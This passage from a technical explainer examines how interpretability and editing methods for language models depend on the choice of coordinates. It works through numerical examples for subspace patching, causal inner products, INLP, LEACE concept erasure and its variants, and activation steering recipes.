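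The coordinates of queries, keys and values can be changed in ways that alter angles but not the network's output, so the identity metric is arbitrary there. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses this metric in a head's query space. Adding a vector r to a query changes its score with the key k by rᵀk, up to a constant factor, and attention shifts only if this change differs between keys. The paper aims to remove the part of r that draws attention away from the few tokens a head relies on. Attention is unchanged if r has zero dot product with every difference between keys, a condition that holds in all equivalent networks or in none. The paper approximates this condition with the projector I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions in which the keys vary most. This projector depends on the coordinates because it uses ordinary length both to rank the key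 directions and to subtract them from r, which is a query displacement.

If the keys have variances 4 and 1 in two coordinates from different RoPE pairs, and r = (1, 1), then projecting the leading key direction out of r leaves (0, 1). Tripling the second key coordinate and dividing the second query coordinate by 3 gives an equivalent network. Its key variances are 4 and 9, so the method now removes the second coordinate and leaves (1, 0). The two edited networks therefore respond to different key coordinates.

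A version that survives would rank directions by solving

Σ_k v = κΣ_q⁻¹v

where Σ_k and Σ_q are the covariances of the keys and queries. The number κ compares how much a step along v disturbs the attention scores with how large that step is relative to the queries' own spread. Removing the top directions under the metric Σ_q⁻¹ then gives the same edit in both networks.

Luo and colleagues' final method applies the same kind of projector to differences between high-attention and low-attention keys. They report that it cuts the damage to other abilities by a factor of 5 to 7 while keeping over 95 percent of the steering effect. The dependence on coordinates doesn't cast doubt on these measurements of the networks as released, but it means that an equivalent copy of the same network could give different results.

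The problem is milder for hidden units that allow rescaling. Rescaling leaves each unit's axis perpendicular to the others, so removing a single unit is safe, but removing a mixture of units is not. For example, if the first of two units doubles, the direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) and w should become (0.5, 1), but the identity metric gives (2, 1). Comparisons between separately trained models have the problem everywhere, even in the residual stream, because their activations may not be related by a rotation.

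### Patching a subspace

Instead of deleting a component, a researcher can replace it with its value on another input. Let s be the activation on that source input, and let R = I − P be the matrix that extracts the component. Subspace patching replaces x with

x + R(s − x)

The edit uses only the displacement s − x, so it doesn't depend on the choice of origin. It is equivalent to a projection with s as the baseline, since x + R(s − x) = s + P(x − s). Averaging the edited activation over many sources gives the projection with their mean as the baseline.

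The result of patching still depends on the metric. Suppose we patch the component along δ from s = (1, 1) into (5, 4). Under the identity metric, the original model's activation becomes (1, 4) and its output is 5. In the twin, s is (3, −2), and the same patch gives (3, 1) and an output of 2. If the metric is Σ⁻¹ instead, the output is 6.5 in both models.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which subspace to patch. The researcher starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as whether one number is larger than another. The hypothesis predicts what the output should be if that variable took its value from a source input. The method then trains a rotation Q so that patching the first k rotated coordinates produces the predicted outputs:

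x + QᵀDQ(s − x)

Here D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. QᵀDQ is always an orthogonal projector under the identity metric, so the method searches only among such projectors.

This is harmless in the residual stream, where rotating the activations just turns one candidate Q into another. At an attention head's values it can decide whether the search succeeds. Suppose a head stores two variables in x₁ and x₂, and the rest of the network uses each separately. Patching the first coordinate is a perfect solution. After the shear A = [1 1; 0 1], the matrix that does the same job is

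A[1 0; 0 0]A⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 0]

This matrix is not symmetric, so no rotation produces it. A researcher studying the second network would report an imperfect alignment, even though both networks store the variable equally well.

If the search allows any invertible matrix S in place of Q, with S⁻¹DS as the patching matrix, the set of candidates is the same in every coordinate system. This doubles the number of free parameters in the projector, from k(d − k) to 2k(d − k), so a good fit needs checking on inputs that the search did not use. The alternative is to whiten the activations first, changing coordinates so that their covariance Σ becomes the identity, and then learn a rotation. This also removes the dependence on coordinates, because the whitened activations of two equivalent networks differ only by a rotation or reflection. But it restricts the search to projectors that are orthogonal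 under Σ⁻¹, for which the component replaced is uncorrelated with the part kept. If the two variables are correlated in the data, the search excludes the right projector.

### Four metrics compared

With the inverse covariance as the metric, the edit removes u together with everything that varies linearly with the reading wᵀ(x − μ), where w = Σ⁻¹u. This is because the covariance between the kept part P(x − μ) and that reading is PΣw = Pu = 0. The identity metric does not guarantee this. However, the inverse covariance depends on the reference inputs, as the mean does, and estimating it takes many more inputs than there are dimensions.

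Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a metric from the vocabulary instead. They work at the last layer, where the model scores each token y by γ(y)ᵀx, with γ(y) the token's vector of output weights. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. For example, the choice between English and French is separable from the choice between male and female, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". It is not separable from the choice between English and Russian. Training does not determine an inner product, so they add the requirement that separable concepts have perpendicular directions in the space of token vectors.

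To find such an inner product they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated over words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. If d mutually separable concepts have directions that form a basis, let G be the matrix with these directions as columns, each scaled to length 1 under M. Their theorem then states that

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. The theorem leaves those d entries free. The authors have no principle for choosing them and set D to the identity, which gives the causal inner product of two token differences g and g′:

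⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀCov(γ)⁻¹g′

The free entries affect only some projections. If two separable concepts lie along the axes, every metric diag(m₁, m₂) makes them perpendicular. Removing (1, 0) then means reading along (1, 0) for any m₁ and m₂, but removing (1, 1) means reading along (m₁, m₂), a direction the theorem does not determine.

Token vectors act as linear functionals on activations, so the matching metric for activations is Cov(γ) rather than its inverse. Removing a concept with token direction g from the final activation uses w = g and u = Cov(γ)⁻¹g. This edit does not change the score differences for separable concepts, because their token directions have zero dot product with u. When activations become Ax, the token vectors become A⁻ᵀγ, so the metric computed from them gives the same inner products for any invertible A.

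Park, Choe and Veitch tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, but to their surprise, the same was true under the ordinary inner product. But under the ordinary product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English-to-French barely overlapped with French-to-German or French-to-Spanish. The causal product corrected both problems. In Gemma-2B, only the causal product reflected meaning. Later work still uses it, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

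Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, object that an edit can hold some score differences fixed and still change probabilities a great deal, because every token's score enters the softmax. They measure distance by the change in the output distribution. For a small displacement ε,

KL(p_x ‖ p_{x+ε}) ≈ ½ εᵀCov[γ | x]ε

where p_x is the model's distribution over tokens and Cov[γ | x] is the covariance of the token vectors under it. If x = 0 and tokens have no biases, all tokens are equally likely and this equals Cov(γ). The causal inner product therefore corresponds to measuring output changes around an activation of zero, far from where the network operates.

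Elsewhere the metric M varies with x. Take three tokens with vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). When all three are equally likely, M is a multiple of [2 −1; −1 2], and removing (1, 1) means reading along (1, 1). When only the first two have any probability, M is a multiple of [1 0; 0 0], and removing (1, 1) means reading along (1, 0). Removing u = (0, 1) is then impossible, since uᵀMu = 0. A fixed projection needs an average of the metric over many inputs. Park, Nief and colleagues, who use the metric for steering, ran into the same degeneracy and added a small multiple of the identity. This brings back the arbitrary metric in exactly the directions where the output metric is zero. Adding a multiple of Cov(γ) instead would avoid this.

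| Metric on activations | Computed from | Survives | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | nothing | rotations, reflections, common scaling | arbitrary at queries, keys and values |
| Σ⁻¹ | activations on reference inputs | any invertible map | changes with the inputs and the layer |
| Cov(γ) | the vocabulary | any invertible map | last layer only; d numbers set by convention |
| Cov[γ given x] | the output distribution | any invertible map | differs between inputs; often singular |

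Proponents of the last two have not worked them out for intermediate layers. The chain rule gives one extension, JᵀCov[γ | x]J, where J is now the derivative of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. This extension transforms correctly, but none of the theory of separable concepts carries over to it.

### What whitening produces by itself

Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ as the inner product is equivalent to whitening the token vectors and then using ordinary angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes nearly everything perpendicular, whatever the model has learned. It mainly criticizes *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up that applies the causal inner product to more than 900 concepts arranged in a hierarchy, such as animals and mammals.

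If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens and its token vectors are in general position, whitening places all the tokens at equal distances from one another. The difference between two tokens is then exactly perpendicular to the difference between any two others. Real models have more tokens than dimensions (32,000 against 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B), so the result holds only approximately. Random directions in d dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines of typical size 1/√d, or about 0.016 for that model. Finding that concepts are nearly perpendicular therefore means little unless their cosines are smaller than this.

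Three controls support the argument. Words for joy were perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced the same pattern as real ones, and token vectors from an untrained model did too. A reader commented on the post that the original plot used axes computed from the words it displayed, so mammals would have appeared in the expected corner anyway.

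This undermines perpendicularity as evidence that a model has learned separate concepts. It also weakens some of the evidence from pairs that are not perpendicular, because several of the 27 concepts share words. For example, "accept" is paired with "accepts" in one concept and with "accepted" in another. If word vectors are all equally far apart, two differences that start from the same word have a cosine of 0.5, so some of the overlap between verb concepts may come from the shared words. Repeating the calculation with random token vectors and the same word lists would show how much.

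Other results still hold. Park, Choe and Veitch found that steps between paired words, such as from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", line up much better than steps between random pairs do, even when the pair under test is left out of the estimate of the direction. If the vectors were random, whitening would make those two steps perpendicular. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The transformation law also holds because it is algebra, and a projection under this metric gives the same result in every equivalent network.

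Near-perpendicularity may even help someone who wants to remove a concept, because the edit then changes few other score differences. But it can be a problem for opposites, as Golechha and colleagues point out. If joy and sadness are perpendicular under the metric, removing one doesn't change the reading for the other, and a researcher who expected both to change needs a different metric. The same warning applies to Σ⁻¹ at any layer. If it is computed from fewer activations than there are dimensions, it makes those activations equidistant regardless of what they represent.

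### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020, to remove attributes such as gender from text representations. The method trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects out its weight vector w, trains a new classifier on the projected data, and repeats until accuracy is close to chance. Each round applies

x → x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw)

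This is ordinary projection through zero under the identity metric, so activations move along the classifier's own weights.

That is why INLP needs so many rounds. In the example, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1), while the classes differ by (2, 0). One round moves every activation along (2, −1), and the class difference becomes

(2, 0) − (4/5)(2, −1) = (0.4, 0.8)

After the projection, the first classifier can no longer distinguish the classes, but they still differ, and a second classifier can detect the remaining difference. Projecting out the second classifier's direction as well leaves no dimensions.

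In general, the first weights are w₁ = Σ⁻¹δ, up to scale. The second classifier fits what remains, so Σw₂ can differ from δ only by a multiple of w₁, which gives w₂ = Σ⁻¹δ + cΣ⁻²δ for some number c. After k rounds, the removed directions span the same space as Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ. The class difference vanishes only when δ lies in that space, which takes as many rounds as there are distinct variances among the principal components that δ involves. In real activations those variances are practically all different, so exact removal would remove nearly every dimension. Stopping near chance accuracy takes fewer rounds, but each round deletes a direction that may carry other information, so a later drop in the network's performance may have little to do with the attribute.

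If activations are moved along δ instead of w, removing one dimension is enough to make the class averages equal in a single step, as long as w applied to δ is nonzero.

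## Erasing a concept with the covariance: LEACE

LEACE changes activations the least of all edits that move them along δ to make two class averages equal. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the method and proved that a concept is hidden from linear classifiers if and only if the class averages are equal.

### What counts as hidden

A linear predictor computes a score wᵀx + b, and a loss function such as cross-entropy grades that score against the true class. A constant predictor gives the same score on every input. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant one. *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent:

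- The activations linearly guard the concept.
- The average activation is the same in every class.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

To see that equal averages are enough, note that the usual losses are convex in the score, so the average loss is at least the loss of the average score. Within class z, whose average activation is μ_z,

average of L(wᵀx + b, z) ≥ L(wᵀμ_z + b, z)

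If every class has the same average μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs wᵀμ + b. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the other direction, we use cross-entropy loss and two classes labelled 0 and 1. The best constant predictor gives class 1 a probability equal to its frequency π. At this predictor, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is the average of (π − z)x, which equals −Cov(x, z). If this covariance is not zero, some small change in w lowers the loss. Since Cov(x, z) = π(1 − π)δ, the covariance is zero exactly when the class averages are equal.

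The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has the value −1 three times in four and 3 otherwise. Both average 0, so logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction. Yet a cutoff at −0.5 classifies 87.5 percent of a balanced sample correctly. A researcher who searches over cutoffs may therefore detect a concept that logistic regression can't.

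### The formula

Let Σ_xz be the matrix of covariances between activations and labels, and let W = Σ^(−1/2) be the matrix that gives the activations variance 1 in every direction. LEACE is

x → x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

where Π is the ordinary orthogonal projector onto the columns of WΣ_xz. In the seven-intervention example, the formula takes the activation (5, 4) through five steps:

1. Centre: subtract the mean (3, 2), which gives (2, 2).
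2. Whiten: multiply by W, which gives (1.15, 1.15).
3. Project onto the whitened class difference Wδ = (1.58, −0.42). The result is half of that vector, (0.79, −0.21).
4. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹, which gives half of δ, (1, 0).
5. Subtract this from the original activation, which gives (4, 4).

With k classes, the class averages differ in at most k − 1 independent directions, so LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

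For two classes we can derive the formula by hand. Consider edits of the form

x → x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ), with wᵀδ = 1

The condition wᵀδ = 1 makes the new class difference δ − δ(wᵀδ) = 0, so all of these edits erase the concept. Under a metric M, the average squared distance that activations move is

(δᵀMδ)(wᵀΣw)

The metric affects only the first factor, which doesn't depend on w. So whatever M is, the best edit minimizes wᵀΣw subject to wᵀδ = 1. Setting the gradient of wᵀΣw proportional to the gradient of the constraint gives Σw ∝ δ, and therefore

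w = Σ⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

In the example, LEACE uses w = (0.5, −0.25) and moves the activations by an average squared distance of 1.5. Ordinary projection around the mean uses w = (0.5, 0) and moves them by 2. In the twin, measured in its own units, LEACE still moves them by 1.5, but ordinary projection moves them by 6. LEACE can make a smaller edit than perpendicular projection, which is the shortest way for each point to reach a given line, because LEACE also optimizes the line.

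No other affine edit does better. Any affine edit that makes the averages equal moves activations by K(x − μ), plus perhaps a constant, where Kδ = δ. For every functional v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(vᵀKΣKᵀv)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≥ (vᵀKδ)² = (vᵀδ)²

The first factor, the variance of the movement's dot product with v, is therefore at least (vᵀδ)²/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). LEACE attains this minimum for every v at once.

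Up to length, w is also the direction used in linear discriminant analysis, the classical method for separating two groups with a line. That method uses the covariance within the classes, here [1 1; 1 2], instead of the overall covariance. The inverse of this matrix times δ is (4, −2), which points the same way as (0.5, −0.25). So LEACE measures the concept with the standard linear detector and then moves the activation along the difference between the classes.

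### Why the coordinates do not matter

A researcher who minimizes ordinary distance in the twin is, in the original's coordinates, minimizing distance under the metric AᵀA. Because the same edit is best under every metric, both researchers arrive at it. The formula confirms this for any number of classes. Written without square roots, its projection matrix is

P = I − Σ_xz(Σ_xzᵀΣ⁻¹Σ_xz)⁺Σ_xzᵀΣ⁻¹

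where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. Substituting AΣ_xz for Σ_xz and AΣAᵀ for Σ turns P into APA⁻¹, and the mean becomes Aμ + t. LEACE is therefore equivariant under all affine maps, which covers every site in a transformer.

The edit still depends on three things that have nothing to do with coordinates.

The first is the labels. A "gender" label taken from pronouns and one taken from first names give different values of δ.

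LEACE's result also depends on the reference data, including how common each class is. Suppose 90 percent of the reference inputs came from the class with average (4, 2), with the same spread within each class as before. The overall mean would be (3.8, 2), and LEACE would send (5, 4) to (4.8, 4) instead of (4, 4). The twin's researcher would get a matching result from the same inputs, but a colleague with a balanced sample would not.

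The site matters too, because class averages that agree before a normalization step can differ after it.

### How implementations bring the coordinates back

The proof assumes an invertible covariance matrix that the code uses without adjustment. Real code often adjusts it.

| Choice in the code | Largest family survived |
|---|---|
| Covariance used as it is, invertible | affine maps |
| Adding a fixed multiple of the identity | isometries |
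| Adding the identity scaled to the average variance | similarities |
| Dropping directions with less than a fixed share of the largest variance | similarities |
| Dropping small singular values of WΣ_xz, after exact whitening | affine maps |
| Pseudo-inverse of a singular covariance | affine maps on the reference data, similarities elsewhere |

Shrinkage is the most common of these adjustments. With few samples, the estimated covariance is noisy and may have no inverse. The survey *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes Ledoit and Wolf's standard remedy, which replaces the sample covariance S with α₁I + α₂S. The same identity term made the two networks' outputs differ in the earlier test with Σ + I.

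Shrinkage does not weaken the erasure, because any w with wᵀδ = 1 makes the class averages equal. It changes only how the rest of the activation moves. Shrinkage toward a suitably scaled identity is harmless in an RMSNorm residual stream, but not at an attention head's values. There, a researcher can stabilize the estimate with more data instead. Unlabelled activations from the same site are enough, because computing the covariance requires no labels. Mixing S with the covariance of a larger unlabelled set, in fixed proportions, also survives every affine map.

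Dropping low-variance directions is worse, because it can leave part of the concept in place. If the code treats every variance below 0.5 as zero, the cutoff has no effect on the original network in the example. But the twin's smaller principal component has a variance of about 0.4, so the code whitens with only the larger one. The edit then shortens the class difference from 2 to 0.94 instead of removing it. Applying the cutoff after whitening avoids this difference between networks, because the singular values of WΣ_xz are the same in both.

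The covariance is singular when the reference activations do not vary in every direction. This always happens right after LayerNorm, which confines its output to d − 1 dimensions, and whenever there are no more samples than dimensions. The edit is still fully determined on the reference data, but not elsewhere, where the usual pseudo-inverse defines it using ordinary perpendicularity and the result can therefore depend on the coordinates. Suppose the data vary only along the first axis, and a new input produces an activation displaced from the mean by (0, 1). Its first coordinate is 0, so the edit leaves the activation unchanged. After the shear A = [1 1; 0 1], the same displacement is (1, 1), and the edit changes it to (0, 1), which corresponds to (−1, 1) in the original coordinates.

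An oblique projection can lengthen individual activations. In the example, a displacement of (0, 2) from the mean becomes (1, 2). To stop the norms from growing, *LEACE* also mixes in an orthogonal projection. This projection is orthogonal in the identity metric, so the mixture no longer survives a shear.

The developers distribute LEACE as a Python library, concept-erasure. Its project page, PyPI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, describes one class that collects means and covariances batch by batch and another that applies the edit. The page documents no settings for shrinkage or cutoffs, so anyone who needs exact equivariance would need to check the installed version's source code for them. The page's example fits a logistic regression to 2,048 artificial points in 128 dimensions. Before erasure at least one weight exceeds 0.1, and afterwards every weight is below 0.0001. The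 regression uses the same points as the eraser, and on new data sampling error alone would make the class averages differ slightly.

### The experiments of 2023

*LEACE* first tested erasure on BERT, a small language model by current standards, using short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Erasing gender from BERT's last layer reduced the accuracy of a linear profession classifier from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. It also narrowed the gap between women and men in the classifier's true-positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom it identified correctly. The root mean square of this gap over professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

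The gap didn't vanish, and when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap grew back to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem because LEACE makes the average activation of all women equal to that of all men, while the gap compares people within one profession. Female nurses and male nurses, for example, can still have different averages. Equal treatment within each profession requires a stronger constraint than linear guardedness.

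The second experiment revisited *amnesic probing*, in which Elazar and colleagues erased a concept from BERT to find out whether the model uses it. The concept was part of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. INLP, the iterative method from the previous section, removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

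The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses the concept. Erasing it with INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6. With LEACE, the damage stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. The LEACE result is more trustworthy because INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

#### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer does not keep it out of later ones, so the paper also introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so fitting every eraser on the unedited model would not work. The procedure fits the first layer's eraser, runs the edited activations through that layer, fits the next eraser on the result, and so on.

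The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven LLaMA and Pythia models with up to 30 billion parameters. They compared LEACE with removing a random subspace of the same dimension and with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the leading singular vectors of Σ_xz under the identity metric. With two classes, SAL is ordinary projection along δ onto a hyperplane through zero.

For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both before any edit and after random erasure. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model. Since LEACE also removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict part of speech, the extra damage from SAL must come from removing other information or from producing unfamiliar activations. A study that used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

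SAL differs from LEACE in both its baseline and its metric, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The edits acted on activations just after normalization, where moving the normalization gains into the next weights rescales each coordinate without changing what the network computes. This rescaling could change SAL's results but not those of exact LEACE.

The random control erases a random 17-dimensional subspace of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions, which contains about 0.4 percent of the activations' variance on average. The directions that separate parts of speech probably contain more, so a control that removed an equal share of the variance would be a fairer test. Scrubbing also seems to damage more than grammar. In Pythia 12B, the loss after LEACE was 3.20 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts each token from its frequency alone.

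### What remains, and what goes too far

LEACE leaves all nonlinear information in place. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one class, and 3 or −3 in the other. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But an MLP with two ReLU units can compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

which is 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. One layer later, the concept is linearly readable again. The paper conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

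The opposite problem appears when Σ_xz has as many independent columns as the activation has dimensions. Π is then the identity matrix, and LEACE replaces every activation with the mean, so erasure becomes mean ablation. This could happen when the concept is the current token, because a model with 4,096 dimensions may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The effect of the erasure could not then be attributed specifically to token information.

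Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, encountered this problem in medicine. They wanted to know what a model learns from raw clinical data beyond the features chosen by experts, so they needed to remove what the raw model's activations share with those features. In their toy example, the raw activation holds four factors whose correlations with the expert features are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact erasure removes all four. Their method whitens both sets of activations, finds the pairs of directions that correlate most strongly, and removes only those whose correlation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the two factors with correlations of 0.3 remain.

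The paper's reason for this approach is that "learned embedding coordinates are arbitrary", and thresholding correlations does survive affine maps. But to stabilize the whitening, the method adds to each covariance a multiple of the identity proportional to the average variance. If a coordinate has variance 0.01 and the added term is also 0.01, a correlation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.49 and falls below the threshold. In an equivalent network that stores the coordinate ten times larger, the same added term would leave the correlation at almost 0.7, and the method would remove it.

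### Using the label, or protecting a second task

Sometimes the researcher knows the label of the activation being edited. EleutherAI, whose members developed LEACE, derived a variant called Oracle LEACE for this case. For a class label, it shifts each class so that the class average equals the overall average. In the example, this shift moves every activation by a distance of 1, so the average squared movement is 1 instead of 1.5. Oracle LEACE is equivariant under all affine maps and does not require inverting a covariance matrix.

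The drawback is that the edit adds information about the label to the activations. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for 70 percent of one class and 30 percent of the other, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 0.2 from the first class and adding 0.2 to the second makes both averages 0.5. But the first class now takes the values −0.2 and 0.8, and the second takes 0.2 and 1.2, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the class every time, compared with 70 percent of the time before the edit. EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on activations edited this way and recommends ordinary LEACE instead.

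Erasing a concept can also remove information the researcher wants to keep. For example, gender and profession are correlated, so erasing one removes some information about the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this with another extension, SPLICE, which erases the concept while leaving the covariance between the activations and a second task unchanged. Of the projections that do both, SPLICE uses the one that moves the activations least.

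For two classes, let c be the covariance between the activations and the second task. The edit still has the form x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) with wᵀδ = 1, but now w must also satisfy wᵀc = 0. Minimizing wᵀΣw under both conditions gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(δ − λc), with λ = cᵀΣ⁻¹δ/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

This edit doesn't depend on the metric, for the same reason as before, so it is also equivariant under all affine maps. If c = (1, 1) in the example, w is (0.5, −0.5), and protecting c raises the average squared movement from 1.5 to 2. If c is parallel to δ, no solution exists, because the edit would have to both remove and preserve the same displacement.

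### Matching more than the averages

Several newer methods remove differences between classes that remain after the averages agree, and most of them need a metric again.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the smallest affine edits that make one class resemble another. One edit adds a vector to match the means, and a second also matches the covariance matrices. Many matrices turn one covariance into another, since any rotation can be applied between whitening with the first and unwhitening with the second, and no single choice is best under every metric. Minimizing ordinary distance selects the only symmetric positive-definite matrix, P, that turns the first covariance into the second. In the twin, the equivalent edit would use APA⁻¹, which is generally not symmetric, so a researcher who minimizes ordinary distance there finds a different edit.

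*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns an orthogonal projection that makes the full distributions of the classes indistinguishable, not just their averages. Whether a projection achieves this depends only on which displacements it deletes, a property the twin shares, but where the edited activation ends up depends on the metric. That dependence hardly matters for training classifiers on the result, but it does matter when the edited activation is put back into the network.

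MANCE, from a preprint by Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), is the most elaborate of the newer methods. They hypothesize that natural activations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that an edit does less harm to other concepts if it stays on that surface. The full version has three stages. The first is LEACE. The second projects out the two leading eigenvectors of the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices, Σ₊ − Σ₋. The third repeatedly trains a small neural network to detect what remains of the concept and moves each activation a short way to hide it, using only directions in which nearby natural activations vary.

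The second stage depends on the coordinates. If the difference matrix has entries 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first coordinate ranks first. Doubling the second coordinate turns the 1 into 4, and now the second coordinate ranks first. A version that survives would solve

(Σ₊ − Σ₋)v = κΣv

and rank the solutions by the size of κ, which compares the difference between the classes with the overall variance. With overall variances of 6 and 1.5, κ is 0.5 and 0.67 both before and after the doubling. The vectors v are functionals, so the edit should read along them and move activations along Σv.

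The third stage uses ordinary distance to find neighbours and to limit each step. To turn the detector's gradient, which is a functional, into a displacement, it splits the gradient along the main directions of local variation and multiplies each part by σ^α, where σ measures how far the neighbours extend in that direction. Avitan and colleagues set α to 1. If α were 2 and every direction were kept, the result would be the local covariance times the gradient, up to a factor, and would transform as a displacement should.

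The third dependence is on the origin. Each update subtracts part of the activation's component along the chosen direction, measured from zero. If that component is 2, the update moves the activation backwards along the direction, but after a shift that turns the 2 into −3, the same rule moves it forwards. None of this matters in an RMSNorm residual stream, which allows no shift and where the method's step limit scales with the activations. All three dependences apply at an attention head's values.

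Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings: three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 attributes of face images under two limits on acceptable damage to other attributes. They report that adding MANCE to earlier erasers improved them, and that the full version beat Obliviator, the strongest previous nonlinear method, under the same limits. Obliviator can also return vectors with a different number of dimensions from the original activation, which makes them hard to put back into the network. All these tests counted erasure as successful if a newly trained classifier could not recover the concept well. A stronger classifier might still recover it. LEACE has a theorem that rules out recovery by a whole class of classifiers, but MANCE has no such theorem once its nonlinear stage has run.

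## Adding a steering vector and setting its strength

Steering needs no baseline and no rule about what to keep, and the addition itself never causes a failure. A displacement v becomes Av under a change of coordinates, so steering survives the change if the recipe for v produces Av in the twin and the rule for the strength α produces the same number in both.

### Where the vector comes from

The table applies six recipes to the seven-intervention example. In that example, the class averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), the covariance is [2 1; 1 2], the output is x₁ + x₂, and the twin has x′ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1, x₂ − 3). Rows with probe weights omit a factor that is the same for both networks.

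| Recipe | v in the original | Av | Recipe followed in the twin | Largest family survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | affine maps |
| Average activation of one class | (4, 2) | (6, 2) | (7, −1) | linear maps, without a shift |
| Leading principal component, length 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) | (0.88, 0.47) | isometries |
| Least-squares probe weights | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −3) | isometries |
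| Probe weights fitted with Σ + I | (3, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −2) | isometries |
| Covariance times least-squares weights | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | affine maps |

A difference in means is a weighted sum of activations whose weights add up to zero. Shifting every activation by t changes a weighted sum by t times the total weight, so a sum with zero total weight doesn't change and is a displacement. The weights in the average of a single class add up to 1, so the twin's average differs from the original's by exactly t. Adding that average to the activation (5, 4) gives an output of 15 in the original and 16 in the twin.

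An RMSNorm residual stream allows no shift of coordinates, so a raw activation passes the test there. It can still be a poor steering vector, because much of it may be the average that all inputs share. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean of all the class averages from the target class's average, so the result is again a displacement.

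Equivariance guarantees only that two researchers with the same data get the same edit. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors for ten concepts from data in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. The centred vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on the steering benchmark AxBench fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Changing coordinates would not reveal this fault, because every equivalent network has it.

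Their remedy is to project the vector onto directions in which the target class varies more than the others do. Let S be the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over the target class, where m is the mean of the class averages, and let S̄ be the same quantity averaged over the other classes. The method keeps the leading eigenvectors of S − rS̄, where r is a chosen weight, and orthogonally projects the steering vector onto their span. With the skewed data, the projected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and a score of 0.543. Across three models and four benchmarks, the method beat every other activation-steering method tested. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the plain difference in means and 1.03 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

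Eigenvectors and perpendicular projection both need a metric. The identity is fine in the residual stream, where this method operates, but not at a head's values. There, one could solve

Sw = κS̄w

for functionals w, keep those with the largest κ, scale each so that wᵀS̄w = 1, and replace the steering vector v with the sum of S̄w(wᵀv) over the ones kept. This transforms as a displacement should, provided that S̄ is invertible.

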